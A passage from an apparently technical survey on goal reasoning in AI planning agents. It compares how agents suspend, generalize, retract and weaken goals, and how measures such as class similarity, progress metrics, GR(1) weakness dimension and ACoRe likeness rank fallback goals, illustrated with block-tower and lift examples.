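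In their example, the car meets a patch of ice as it begins a turn. With the second loop switched off, the agent notices that the car is off course and turns the wheel further, as it would on a dry road, and the car hits the building on the far corner. With the second loop on, the agent notices that its actions aren't having their usual effects. It suspends the goal of following the route and brings the safety goals to the foreground. It steers in the direction the car is moving and brakes until it regains control. The car misses its turn and stops beyond the ice. The agent then resumes its normal goals, finds that it has passed the intersection, and plans a new route. It also adds ice to its list of road hazards, so it drives around the next patch.

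This demonstration covers one scenario, and Bobrow and colleagues call their model of foreground and background goals very simple. It does show why suspending a goal doesn't weaken it. The agent had the safety goals before the skid and still has the route goal during it, so it only changes which goals it acts on. The one goal it gives up for good is turning at that intersection. It replaces this with another way of reaching the destination, which is the parent goal and stays the same.

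*An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2014) defines dropping, aborting, suspending and resuming a goal as separate operations for BDI agents, which are programs with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Cox and his colleagues change goals with the function β, which returns a goal and has no output that means "the same goal, but later". MIDCA could still represent a suspension by simply moving a goal from its list of selected goals back to its separate list of pending goals.

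### Moving to a sibling

In the town centre example, the fighting moves to a place next to the centre, and the new goal is to secure that place. The two goals are more like siblings in a hierarchy. The example fits neither of these cases, because the new goal isn't equivalent to the old one and the agent has no reason to return to the old one later.

To move to a sibling, an agent takes one step up and then a different step down. Suppose the predicate on has three children:

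```
on
├── stable-on
├── nailed-on
└── balanced-on
```

An agent with nails but no mortar can generalize stable-on(C,A) to on(C,A) and then specialize it to nailed-on(C,A). The published definitions don't allow both steps in one call of β. Generalization requires a shortage of resources for the current goal, specialization requires a surplus, and the choose function tests both conditions on the original goal. Two calls might work, but nothing in the definitions would stop the agent from specializing on(C,A) back to stable-on(C,A).

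Usually, neither of two sibling goals entails the other. For example, a joint can have mortar and no nails, or nails and no mortar. Some siblings even exclude each other. A can't be on D and beside D at once, so an agent that replaces on(A,D) with beside(A,D) will make its original goal false by achieving the new one.

What the two goals do share is whatever follows from their common parent:

| Old goal | Shared parent | New goal | A purpose that survives | A purpose that doesn't |
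|---|---|---|---|---|
| on(A,D) | touching(A,D) | beside(A,D) | There is no gap between A and D | A is above D |
| stable-on(C,A) | on(C,A) | balanced-on(C,A) | C is above A | C stays on A in a shake |
| Some truck is in Paris | Some vehicle is in Paris | Some van is in Paris | Something in Paris can carry a parcel | Something in Paris can carry 20 tonnes |

If the shared parent entails the purpose, so does every goal below it, and the agent can substitute any of these goals for another. If it doesn't, a substitute may still happen to serve the purpose. Nails would also hold C in place during a shake, although on(C,A) doesn't entail that C stays in place. But an agent that knows only that the goals share a parent can't tell that nailing serves the purpose and balancing doesn't.

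A designer can fix this by adding a class fixed-on, with stable-on and nailed-on below it and balanced-on outside it. If the domain theory states that whatever is fixed on a block stays there during a shake, the agent can find the highest class that still entails its purpose and treat everything below that class as a safe substitute.

For the town, the obvious ancestor is "some place is secure". An empty field would satisfy it, so it doesn't express any purpose the agent is likely to have. If the agent wants to control the fighting, a better ancestor is

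{fighting(x), secured(x)},

where x is the place where the fighting is when the agent chooses its goal. (Otherwise the agent could satisfy the formula by starting a fight in a place it already holds.) When the fighting moves, this goal stays the same and a different place fits it, so the agent has weakened nothing that it cared about. But if the agent wanted the town centre because there is a hospital in it, the adjacent place is no substitute, even though the change of goal looks identical.

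### Dropping a conjunct and deleting a goal

Retracting an atom makes a goal logically weaker unless the remaining atoms already imply that atom. If the agent drops stable-on(B,C) from {stable-on(A,D), stable-on(C,A), stable-on(B,C)}, the goal becomes weaker, because a tower with a dry top joint satisfies the new goal but not the original. Dropping on(A,D) from {stable-on(A,D), on(A,D)} changes nothing, because stable-on(A,D) implies on(A,D) under the tower's domain theory.

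When an agent deletes a goal from its agenda, there is no new goal to compare with the old one. Treating the agenda as a conjunction, so that deleting a goal drops a conjunct, misrepresents an agent that achieves its goals one after another. Such an agent can achieve on(A,B) and then on(B,A), although no state satisfies both. We can compare the agendas before and after the deletion if we read each entry as a condition on the agent's whole history, such as "at some time A is on B". The shorter agenda then allows more histories, so it is weaker, but no weaker goal has replaced the deleted one.

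Whether an agent has deleted a goal or dropped a conjunct can depend on how its goals are encoded. MIDCA handles the three stable-on atoms as separate goals, so removing one atom would delete a goal, whereas a planner with all three atoms in a single goal would drop a conjunct.

Neither substitution nor retraction includes a rule for when to stop. An agent that retracts goals until only achievable ones remain could retract all of them, because doing nothing satisfies an empty goal set. It therefore needs a way to determine how little it must drop.

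### Searching the subsets

A goal of n atoms has 2ⁿ subsets, and inclusion orders them, with the full goal as the strongest and the empty set as the weakest. If a plan achieves a set of atoms, it also achieves every subset, so the solvable sets are all at the weak end. For the tower with one piece of mortar, the boundary comes after the first atom:

| Mortared joints in the goal | Number of subsets | Solvable with one piece of mortar? |
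|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | no |
| 2 | 3 | no |
| 1 | 3 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | yes |

Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, describe two ways to find this boundary. Systematic weakening starts from the full goal:

1. Ask a planner whether the set is solvable, and store the answer.
2. If it isn't, add to the list every set that results from dropping one atom.
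3. Repeat until no untested sets are left.

The stored answers then show which sets are minimal unsolvable subsets. Systematic strengthening starts from the empty set instead and adds one atom at a time to each solvable set.

In the worst case, the number of planner calls grows exponentially with the number of atoms. Which search is faster depends on where the boundary is. For the four-block tower, both take seven calls. For a tower with ten joints, the difference is large:

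| Pieces of mortar | Calls when weakening | Calls when strengthening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 56 |
| 9 | 11 | 1,024 |

Each call is a planning problem. Eifler and colleagues reduce the work by reusing what the planner learns about dead ends in one set when it tests the next sets.

Dropping a minimal correction set leaves a solvable goal that would become unsolvable if any dropped atom were restored, but such goals can differ in size. Suppose an agent has to fix a lamp bracket and mortar two joints with only two pieces of mortar. The bracket takes both pieces and each joint takes one. The agent can achieve a goal of one atom by fixing the bracket, or a goal of two atoms by mortaring both joints. Either choice uses all the mortar, so neither goal can be enlarged.

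The search also shows the owner what she has to give up. If the plan is to mortar B to C and she asks why C won't be mortared to A, the answer is that she would lose the joint between B and C. Eifler and colleagues base such answers on entailment, where φ entails ψ if every available plan that satisfies φ also satisfies ψ. In their example, a truck has to deliver three packages. With 13 units of fuel, delivering one particular package entails failing to deliver at least one of the others, but with 16 units it doesn't.

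This relation helps explain conflicts, but it can't be used to rank fallbacks for an unreachable goal, because a goal that no available plan achieves entails every goal in this sense.

In later work, Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues report search algorithms that vastly outperform the earlier ones and also handle temporal-logic conditions on a whole plan. In *Iterative Oversubscription Planning with Goal-Conflict Explanations*, Eifler, Fišer and colleagues say that exact answers are still feasible only for fairly small problems, so they consider only plans that stay close to a policy, a rule for choosing actions, learned beforehand by a program. One way they measure closeness is by counting the steps at which a plan departs from the policy's choice.

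This method can report conflicts that don't exist, but it can't miss a real one, because if no plan achieves a set of goals, no plan near the policy does either. When the full goal is unsolvable, a conflict found this way isn't always part of a real one, although the paper claims it is. Suppose the goal is to mortar two joints and paint B, and the agent has one piece of mortar and plenty of paint. The only real conflict is between the two joints. If the policy never paints anything and the search stays close to it, the method reports "B is painted" as unsolvable by itself. An agent that relied on the report would drop a goal it could easily have achieved.

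A conflict between goals can also be resolved by changing a resource or deadline instead of dropping a goal. Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann look for the smallest such change, so the owner could be told, "With one more piece of mortar, you could have both joints."

Searching the subsets can also find the dry joints that generalization produces, if the goal lists them. Adding on(A,D), on(C,A) and on(B,C) to the three stable-on atoms doesn't change which states satisfy the goal, but it gives the goal 64 subsets, of which 32 are solvable with one piece of mortar. Three of these can't be enlarged without becoming unsolvable, and they describe the three towers with one mortared joint. Dropping stable-on(C,A) from the longer list has the same result as generalizing it to on(C,A). So for plain atoms, generalizing one step up the hierarchy is equivalent to retracting an atom from a goal that lists its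 own consequences.

### Noticing that a reason has gone

An agent may retract a goal because it can't achieve it, or because it no longer has a reason to pursue it, even if achieving it would be easy. The rationale-based monitors that Veloso and colleagues built into the planner Prodigy can detect some cases where the reason no longer holds.

These monitors watch the facts behind Prodigy's planning decisions and fire when one of them changes. Some belong to the current plan, and others to plans that Prodigy considered and set aside:

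| What the monitor watches | Change | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A precondition in the current plan | becomes false | add steps, or switch plans |
| A precondition in the current plan | becomes true | cut the steps meant to achieve it |
| A condition in the current plan that no action can achieve | becomes false | switch plans |
| The objects covered by an "every" condition in the current plan | more of them | add steps, or switch plans |
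| The objects covered by an "every" condition in the current plan | fewer of them | cut steps |
| A condition in a plan set aside earlier | becomes true | switch to that plan |

An agent can cut steps from its plan because their goal has already been achieved or because that goal is no longer required. Suppose the agent plans to mortar C to A, and a neighbour does it first. The agent can cut its own steps, but C must still be joined to A at the end, so the agent has to restore those steps if somebody pulls C off. In one of Prodigy's test domains, the goal is to make a river impassable, which requires destroying every crossing that troops could use. If a crossing goes out of use, Prodigy cuts the planning for it. The requirement to destroy that crossing is gone too, because the goal covers only crossings that troops could use.

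Veloso and colleagues add in a footnote that the planner must check whether a part has some other role before cutting it. The same caution applies to dropping a goal that has several parents.

In their experiments, they changed the world during planning in a small artificial domain. When a shorter plan became possible, the planner with monitors finished sooner, although it saved less time if the change came late. When the change made false a condition that no action could restore, the planner without monitors produced plans that didn't work. Checking the monitors added little overhead in this domain, but the researchers expected that a large number of them might add a lot.

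Dannenhauer and Cox extended the technique from the reasons for parts of a plan to changes that affect the agent's goals. *Explanation-based Goal Monitors for Autonomous Agents* (Dannenhauer, Molineaux and Cox, 2019) deals with goals that an agent formed because something contradicted its expectations. A program called DiscoverHistory generates explanations of what could have caused the contradiction. An agent that found water on the floor might explain it by a hole in the roof and adopt the goal of mending the roof. If it later learned that somebody had spilled a bucket, it would no longer have a reason to mend the roof.

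### Out of reach, or no longer needed

An agent can therefore drop stable-on(B,C) because it has no mortar or because the owner no longer needs the joint. Cohen and Levesque's relativized goals allow for both grounds. The remaining goal is the same in either case, so the class hierarchy and entailment count the two retractions as equal. By contribution to the parent goal they are very different, and so are the right next steps:

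| | The goal is out of reach | The reason has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Parent goal | still unmet | met some other way, or abandoned |
| Looking for a weaker goal | worthwhile | pointless |
| If a cart of mortar arrives | go back to the original goal | do nothing |

An agent that confuses retraction with generalization can err in either direction. If the owner has sold the lamp and the agent generalizes stable-on to on, it builds a tower without mortar that nobody wants. If the mortar has run out and the agent drops the goal, it never considers using nails. The published preconditions for generalization test only whether resources are short, so an agent using them could make the first mistake whenever the lamp is sold and the mortar has also run out.

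The agent should first check whether the reason for the goal still holds. This may take only a question to the owner or a look at a stored fact, whereas finding out whether the goal is reachable can take a lot of computation. If the reason no longer holds, the agent doesn't need to know whether the goal was reachable.

A planner's failure is also weaker evidence that a goal is unreachable than it might seem. The planner may have run out of time, or mortar may arrive tomorrow. Cohen and Levesque let an agent give up a goal as unreachable only if it believes that the goal will never be true. Until then, suspending the goal is safer than dropping it. The agent can build the dry tower in the meantime and return to the original goal if it gets the chance. Bobrow and colleagues point out that good surprises can trigger a change of goal just as bad ones do, for example when an agent finds something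 useful for a suspended goal. An agent that had deleted the goal would not recognize mortar as useful when it arrived.

The reason for a goal can also return after it lapses, as when fog lifts or an owner who has sold one lamp buys another. An agent that dropped a goal each time its reason lapsed and readopted it each time the reason returned could keep picking up block C and putting it down again. Veloso and colleagues left open how a planner should decide whether to act when a monitor fires.

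## Choosing among weaker goals: measures of how much has been given up

An agent that can't reach its goal can usually reach several weaker ones, and an ordering of goals may not determine which to choose. Cox and his colleagues ask the agent to alter its goal "minimally" and end up with a "similar" one. Five years later, *Agent Goal Management Using Goal Operations* (Kondrakunta, Gogineni and Cox, 2022) still asks for this without explaining how to measure the difference between two goals.

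Researchers in neighbouring fields have proposed measures that could compare weaker goals by how much of the original goal is lost. A useful measure should agree with entailment, so that giving up more never counts as a smaller loss. It shouldn't depend on how finely a designer divided the hierarchy. It should also give different scores to two fallbacks when only one of them serves the parent goal.

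### Similarity through a shared ancestor

Ralph Bergmann, whose notation for class hierarchies Cox and his colleagues borrowed, also worked on similarity between classes. In his approach, the designer gives each class that has children a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers never fall on the way down the tree. Two different leaves are as similar as the number at their nearest shared ancestor, and a leaf has similarity 1 to itself. Suppose the designer chooses these numbers:

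```
touching (0.3)
├── on (0.7)
│   ├── stable-on
│   ├── nailed-on
│   └── balanced-on
└── beside
```

Mortar and nails then have a similarity of 0.7, and so do mortar and balancing. The similarity of stable-on to beside is only 0.3.

The goal on(A,D) names a class with subclasses, so it needs a further rule. One cautious choice is to use the number assigned to on itself, because every way of being on D is at least that similar to mortar. If we average over the joints, a tower with one mortared joint and two dry ones scores (1 + 0.7 + 0.7)/3 = 0.8, and a dry tower scores 0.7.

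Along a single branch these scores agree with entailment; for example, "on" gets 0.7 and "touching" gets 0.3. But the scores don't show whether a step up the tree weakens a goal or strengthens it. Raising "truck" to "vehicle" lowers the similarity score by the same amount in "some truck is in Paris" as in "every truck has passed inspection", although it makes the Paris goal easier and the inspection goal harder.

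The scores also don't depend on the parent goal. Nailing and balancing both score 0.7, although only nailing holds when the tower is shaken. The tower with a firm base and the tower with a firm top both score 0.8, even if the owner has screwed a cable to A and D. Adding a class fixed-on above mortar and nails, with the number 0.9, would rank nailing ahead of balancing, but only a designer who knew that somebody might shake the tower would think of adding it.

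### Degrees of satisfaction

Most agent programs treat a goal as either complete or incomplete. In *Quantifying the progress of goals in intelligent agents*, Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022) argue that a finer scale would help an agent decide, for example, whether to finish a goal before turning to an emergency. They describe several earlier versions of the idea, including a function Haddawy and Hanks defined in 1992 that scores how far each proposition satisfies a goal. Vukovic and Robinson later used this function to reformulate failed goals.

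Zhou, van der Torre and Zhang (2008) used partial implication, a relation that holds when achieving one proposition achieves part of another. For instance, mortaring A to D achieves part of the goal of mortaring all three joints. The relation allows an agent to recognize a partial success but not to measure it, so an agent with one piece of mortar learns only that mortaring any one of the three joints would be a partial success.

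In Van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith (2010), a goal has a progress metric and a minimum value, and the agent considers the goal satisfied once the metric reaches the minimum. If the metric is the scoring rule from the MIDCA experiment, the fully mortared tower scores 7 points. With one piece of mortar the agent can reach 5, so it lowers the minimum from 7 to 5.

Lowering a minimum always gives a logically weaker or equivalent goal, because every state that scores at least 7 also scores at least 5. The design of the hierarchy matters little as long as the metric doesn't refer to it. The weakness of this approach is that the metric can give different states the same score. A tower with a firm base and a tower with a firm top both score 5, so with a minimum of 5 the planner may build either.

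Harland and colleagues add a detailed method for computing progress, which Van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith did not give. The method estimates progress from the resources an agent has used and the effects it has brought about. It covers goals of reaching a state and goals of maintaining one, such as a rover's goal of keeping enough charge to get back to its base.

Progress of this kind can be a poor guide to a fallback's value. A simple resource estimate divides the resources the agent has used by the sum of those and the resources it still needs. After the agent mortars one of three joints, the estimate is 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. If the agent instead drops a piece of mortar in a puddle, the estimate is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, even though the tower has no mortared joints.

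Letier and van Lamsweerde (2004) took a different approach, also for requirements engineering. According to Harland and colleagues, they determine the probability that alternative designs satisfy a goal, and pass their measures up and down between goals and subgoals. Here is a version for the tower. Suppose that in a shake a mortared joint holds with probability 0.9 and a dry one with probability 0.5, and that the joints hold or fail independently:

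| Tower | The whole tower survives | A stays on D |
|---|---|---|
| All joints mortared | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73 | 0.9 |
| Only the bottom joint mortared | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.23 | 0.9 |
| Only the top joint mortared | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.23 | 0.5 |
| All joints dry | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.13 | 0.5 |

Under this measure, the two towers with one mortared joint score the same when they serve the purpose equally well and differently when they don't. No other measure in this section does this, because only these numbers depend on the parent goal. Someone therefore has to supply the parent goal, along with the probabilities.

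If a fallback makes the parent goal certain, every goal stronger than the fallback does too, but this does not follow when the probabilities are below 1. For example, if the parent goal is to have a tower standing before dark and mortaring takes an hour, the agent may have a better chance with dry joints than with mortared ones.

### Counting the behaviours that a goal allows

Engineers often write specifications for automatically generated controllers in GR(1) (Generalized Reactivity of rank 1), a restricted form of temporal logic that divides a specification into assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the controller must provide. Weaker assumptions are desirable because the controller then works in more environments. But often neither of two candidate assumptions entails the other, so entailment cannot show which is weaker. *A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae* (Cavezza,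 Alrajeh and György, 2018) measures weakness by how many behaviours a formula allows.

A behaviour here is an infinite sequence of states, so there is no point in counting whole behaviours. Instead, Cavezza and colleagues use the Hausdorff dimension, a quantity from fractal geometry. For most simple formulas it gives the rate at which the number of possible beginnings grows as the beginnings get longer. If a formula requires one condition to hold at every moment, there are n yes-or-no variables, and k of their 2ⁿ combinations satisfy the condition, then

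dimension = log₂(k)/n.

With one variable for each joint of the tower, true when the joint has mortar, this gives:

| What must always hold | Combinations allowed | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| All three joints have mortar | 1 of 8 | 0 |
| The bottom joint has mortar | 4 of 8 | 0.67 |
| The top joint has mortar | 4 of 8 | 0.67 |
| At least one joint has mortar | 7 of 8 | 0.94 |
| Nothing | 8 of 8 | 1 |

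A higher number means a weaker formula. An agent choosing a fallback should look for the lowest number it can achieve, to give up as little as possible, whereas an engineer choosing assumptions looks for the highest. For the agent, the firm base and the firm top tie again.

Cavezza and colleagues set out three axioms for a measure of weakness:

1. If one formula implies another, the implied formula scores at least as high.
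2. If one formula allows at least as many beginnings of every sufficiently large length, it scores at least as high.
3. If one formula implies another and the reverse is false, the implied formula scores strictly higher.

Cavezza and colleagues prove that the dimension satisfies the first axiom but can violate the third. Their counterexample, transferred to the tower, compares "the tower always stands" with "whenever the tower stands, it still stands at the next moment". With one variable, both have dimension 0. An agent that never lays a block satisfies the second formula, so an agent that relied on the score could give up a standing tower for no tower at all and register no loss. This tie can't happen between conditions on a single moment, like those in the table. More generally, they prove that the third axiom holds for conditions the system must always satisfy when the weaker one is "strongly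 connected", meaning roughly that no step permanently rules out earlier possibilities.

They also say that the measure satisfies the second axiom, but this can't be true of all temporal formulas. Any finite history can be extended to a behaviour in which the tower eventually stands forever. By the second axiom, no formula should then score higher than "eventually, the tower always stands", yet that formula's dimension is 0.

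The dimension alone doesn't distinguish between requirements that something happen infinitely often, because they leave every beginning possible. Cavezza and colleagues therefore add a second number, the dimension of the behaviours that such requirements exclude. If the first numbers tie, the formula that excludes less counts as weaker. Their example is a controller for a lift with three floors. From strongest to weakest, the scores are:

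| Added assumption about the passengers | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| If nobody is pressing a button, somebody does at the next step | 0.7746 | 0 |
| Somebody presses button 1 infinitely often | 0.7925 | 0.695 |
| Somebody presses button 2 or 3 infinitely often | 0.7925 | 0.5975 |
| Somebody presses some button infinitely often | 0.7925 | 0.5 |

Neither of the two middle assumptions entails the other, but the measure ranks them sensibly, because a requirement that leaves a choice of buttons is easier to satisfy.

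To see how often this helps, they scored the assumptions that an existing program had generated for AMBA, a protocol for devices that share a connection on a chip. With two devices, implication separated 23 of 36 pairs of formulas and the measure separated 32. With four devices, implication separated 94 of 136 pairs and the measure separated 108. With eight devices there were 158 formulas. Scoring all of them took 15 hours, and only a small fraction of the 12,403 pairs could be checked for implication in that time.

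The measure breaks more ties, but these figures are not evidence that it breaks them well. In a version of the lift with an alarm, assuming that nobody ever presses button 1 scores 0.3694, and assuming that the alarm never sounds scores 0.3746. The first assumption means the lift never goes to floor 1, while the second excludes only emergencies. The measure puts them in the order one would expect, but the difference of about 0.005 does not reflect how much losing the service would matter to a passenger on floor 1.

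### Likeness to the original

*ACoRe* (Carvalho, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that revises conflicting goals and scores each candidate revision by its similarity to the original. In a typical case, a mine pump must be switched off when there is methane, to avoid an explosion, and switched on when the water is high. The two goals conflict only when high water and methane occur together.

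Engineers had already proposed two repairs by hand. One no longer requires the pump to run in high water if there is methane, and the other no longer requires it to stop for methane if the water is high. Each repair weakens one goal by adding a condition to it.

ACoRe uses two kinds of likeness. Syntactic likeness compares the texts, using the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other:

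syntactic likeness = (length of the longer text − distance)/length of the longer text.

The text stable-on(A,D) has 14 characters. Deleting "stable-" takes 7 edits, so on(A,D) scores (14 − 7)/14 = 0.5. Changing D to C takes one edit, so stable-on(A,C) scores 13/14 ≈ 0.93. By this measure, mortaring A to the wrong block is a smaller change than placing it on the right block without mortar. The score has little to do with entailment, and it would change if the designer renamed stable-on to firm-on.

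Semantic likeness is the number of behaviours that satisfy both specifications divided by the number that satisfy at least one. ACoRe estimates these numbers for behaviours up to a fixed length. When the new goal is a weakening of the old one, the ratio is the number of behaviours that satisfy the old goal divided by the number that satisfy the new one, so weakening a goal further never raises the exact score.

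If we consider a single moment in the mine pump example and ignore the pump's effect on the water, four of the eight combinations of high water, methane and pump satisfy both goals. Each repair allows one more combination, in which there is both high water and methane, with the pump off under the first repair and on under the second. Both repairs therefore score 4/5 = 0.8. They also make equally small additions to the original text, so syntactic similarity doesn't distinguish them either. But in that added combination, the first repair lets the mine flood and the second risks an explosion. If the miners have already left, the owner may care mostly about the flood.

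The score also depends on the length of the behaviours. Over ten independent moments, the same repair scores 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so it makes sense to compare scores only when they are computed for behaviours of the same length.

One of ACoRe's search methods takes a weighted sum of four scores, with weights of 0.7 for resolving the conflicts and 0.1 each for consistency, syntactic similarity and semantic similarity. For the single-moment pump, replacing both goals with "true" scores at least 0.1 + 0.7 + 0.05 = 0.85. The semantic term is 0.05 because half of the eight combinations satisfied the original goals. Either of the engineers' repairs scores at most 0.98, so the penalty for giving up both goals is small, at most 0.13.

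Carvalho and colleagues tested ACoRe on 25 specifications, running each search method ten times with up to 1,000 candidates per run. Both genetic algorithms, which recombine and mutate candidate goals, found at least one resolution for every specification. Eight of the specifications also had a repair written by hand. The genetic algorithms found an equivalent or more general repair for three of these eight, and an unguided search, which made random changes without using the scores, did so for two. The difference of one repair is only slight evidence that the scores help.

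### What an extra class does to the scores

Suppose the designer now adds the class clay-on from the earlier example between on and stable-on. The table gives the scores for the fallback from stable-on(A,D) to on(A,D) before and after this change. It includes a version of similarity that some designers compute from the tree instead of setting by hand. This version is twice the depth of the two classes' shared ancestor, divided by the sum of the two classes' depths.

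| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity from depth in the tree | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Similarity set by hand at the ancestor | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Probability that a dry joint keeps A on D | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Dimension of "A is always on D" | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Semantic likeness, for one moment | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Syntactic likeness | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The counting measures change because "on" used to cover two kinds of joint and now covers three. This can change what the agent does. Suppose it must relax either this joint or a delivery by truck, in a tree where truck is below vehicle and vehicle is below object. Relaxing truck to vehicle scores 0.80 by depth. That ties with the joint's score before the designer adds clay-on and beats it afterwards, so the agent would then keep the mortar and relax the delivery by sending a van.

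Scores that come from outside the tree hold steady. That includes the number set by hand, provided that the designer leaves it at 0.7.

### Weakening only as far as necessary

In some recent work on specifications, the aim is to find the strongest weakening that works, without using scores. Andrew (2025), in *Weakening Goals in Logical Specifications*, defines a weakening of a property as one that allows a superset of its behaviours, so the original again entails the weaker property. For example, a system that can land in high or low wind might be able to land only in low wind after damage. Andrew weakens such properties step by step, using counterexamples, and asks what happens to other components that relied on the original property.

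Andrew, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample-Guided Interval Weakening*, apply the method to time limits. Their example is a lift that should arrive within 30 seconds of a call. Its main motor fails, and the backup motor is slower. The program starts with the original limit and repeats two steps:

1. A model checker, which searches a system's possible behaviours, looks for one that breaks the limit. If there is none, the program stops.
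2. The program extends the limit just enough to allow that behaviour.

If the model checker finds a wait of 42 seconds, the limit becomes 42. If it then finds a wait of 60 seconds and nothing longer, the limit becomes 60 and the program stops. Each counterexample is infinitely long but eventually repeats a fixed loop, so the program needs to examine only a finite part of it.

Andrew and colleagues prove that the program finds the strongest possible change to the limit or establishes that no change would be enough. The proof relies on the fact that, with the starting point fixed, the shorter of any two time limits entails the longer, so there is only one way to give up as little as possible. The weaker goals for a tower with three joints can't all be ordered this way. Nor could those for a lift with two adjustable limits, say for arriving and for closing its doors, because the engineer might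 be able to tighten one by loosening the other.

Even the best achievable result may also fail to serve its purpose. If the motor can bring the lift in 60 seconds at best, that is still too slow for somebody who needs it within 45 seconds to catch a train.

Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, add the option of weakening what a system assumes before weakening what it guarantees. Their example is an arbiter, a circuit that gives two devices access to a shared connection on a chip. It guarantees that it will eventually grant every request, never serve both devices at once, and grant nothing while the connection is locked. It assumes that nobody ever locks the connection, and if somebody does, the guarantees no longer apply.

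A repair is valid if it allows the behaviour that broke the assumption, weakens the assumptions, leaves the guarantees the same or weaker, and still admits a working controller. Replacing every assumption and guarantee with "true" meets these conditions, so choosing among valid repairs requires a further criterion. An earlier method deleted the assumption, along with the guarantee about the locked connection. Georgescu and colleagues point out that it is enough to assume the connection is unlocked again and again. The controller can then wait for it to unlock, and all the guarantees still hold.

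They also suggest assuming only that nobody locks the connection while a device has access. They count this repair as keeping every guarantee, but that looks doubtful. The connection could stay locked forever, and then the controller could serve a waiting device only by granting access to a locked connection, which would violate a guarantee and make the assumption false.

Georgescu and colleagues rank repairs using axioms based on entailment. For example, if two repairs make equivalent assumptions, the one with the stronger guarantees is better. The result is a partial order, and they accept that some pairs of repairs can't be ranked without knowing the designer's priorities. In their five case studies, a program that learns weaker formulas consistently did better than a baseline that only deletes broken assumptions and unachievable guarantees, and it found repairs that kept all the original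 guarantees.

The same idea could help the builder. If it wrongly assumed that mortar would always be on hand, it could assume instead that a cart brings some now and then. It could then keep the goal of a fully mortared tower, though the owner would have to wait for it.

### When several operations apply

When something goes wrong, an agent can weaken its goal, but it may also be able to pursue another goal from its agenda, form a new one or hand the original goal to another agent. The function choose, as Cox and his colleagues define it, keeps every transformation whose preconditions hold. Later work from the same group tries to pick one operation.

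*The Rational Selection of Goal Operations and the Integration of Search Strategies* (Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated underwater vehicle that surveys 25 cells of a marine sanctuary for places with many fish. Sometimes a remora, a fish that clings to larger animals, attaches to the vehicle and halves its speed. Currents can also carry the vehicle away, and obstacles can block it.

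When something unexpected happens, the agent forms a goal to deal with it and selects another goal from its agenda. If it estimates that the anomaly affects the selected goal, it deals with the anomaly first. Otherwise, it pursues the selected goal. For example, a remora slows the vehicle everywhere, so the agent flies backwards to shake it off. A blocked path to one cell leaves the others open, so the agent surveys a different cell.

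They compared this rule with two agents that always made the same choice, from 100 starting points with one cluster of fish. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when an agent finds most of the real clusters and reports few false ones.

| Anomalies | Always selects another goal | Always forms a new goal | Chooses by affected goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remoras and currents | 0.760 | 0.766 | 0.908 |
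| Remoras, currents and blocked paths | 0.697 | 0.765 | 0.872 |

The procedure from 2022 adds goal change. The agent estimates how badly the anomaly affects its goals and its own condition and how often it is likely to recur, rating each effect high or low. It sorts goals into crisis, preservation and achievement goals, in that order of priority. It also estimates how many of its goals it can afford, and counts its resources as sufficient if the answer is more than 85%. Then it applies these rules in order:

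1. If any effect is high and resources are sufficient, form a new goal.
2. If all effects are low, resources are sufficient, and selecting and changing lead to different types of goal, choose the operation whose goal has the higher priority.
3. If all effects are low, resources are sufficient and the types are the same, choose the operation that uses fewer resources.

The researchers say that a designer can add a further rule, under which an agent with insufficient resources delegates its goal.

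These rules fit awkwardly with the definition of generalization, which applies only when resources are short. With one piece of mortar for three joints, the agent has enough mortar for 33% of its goals, so its resources are insufficient and none of the three rules applies. The rules would let it change a goal only if the shortage were slight. For example, it passes the test with six pieces of mortar for seven joints, which is enough for 86% of its goals, but fails with five pieces for six joints, which is enough for 83%.

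Perhaps the test is meant to apply to the goals that each operation would produce. A dry joint needs no mortar, so generalizing would pass. But the third rule then favours the operation with the lowest cost, and the lowest-cost goals are often the weakest. An agent choosing between mortaring one joint and stacking another dry would choose the dry joint, regardless of why the owner wanted the joint. One remedy would be to apply the two-parents test before comparing costs, so that the agent considers only changes that leave the parent goal achievable.

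Kondrakunta and colleagues tested the procedure in the marine simulation and in a world of towers, where an arsonist burns finished towers and a thief steals blocks. In the tower experiment, each type of agent ran 2,000 trials, with five to ten towers to build before a deadline. Agents that used the rules did better than agents that chose operations at random, which did better than agents that ignored anomalies. In the marine simulation, the agents with the rules gradually caught up with an agent in a world without anomalies.

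These experiments do not test whether the agent chooses good fallbacks. The measure of success was the percentage of the main goals that the agent achieved by the deadline. In the tower world, the researchers describe a choice between catching the culprit and continuing to build, and in their worked marine example the choice is between forming a goal and selecting one. The agent does not have to decide how much of a goal to give up in either case.
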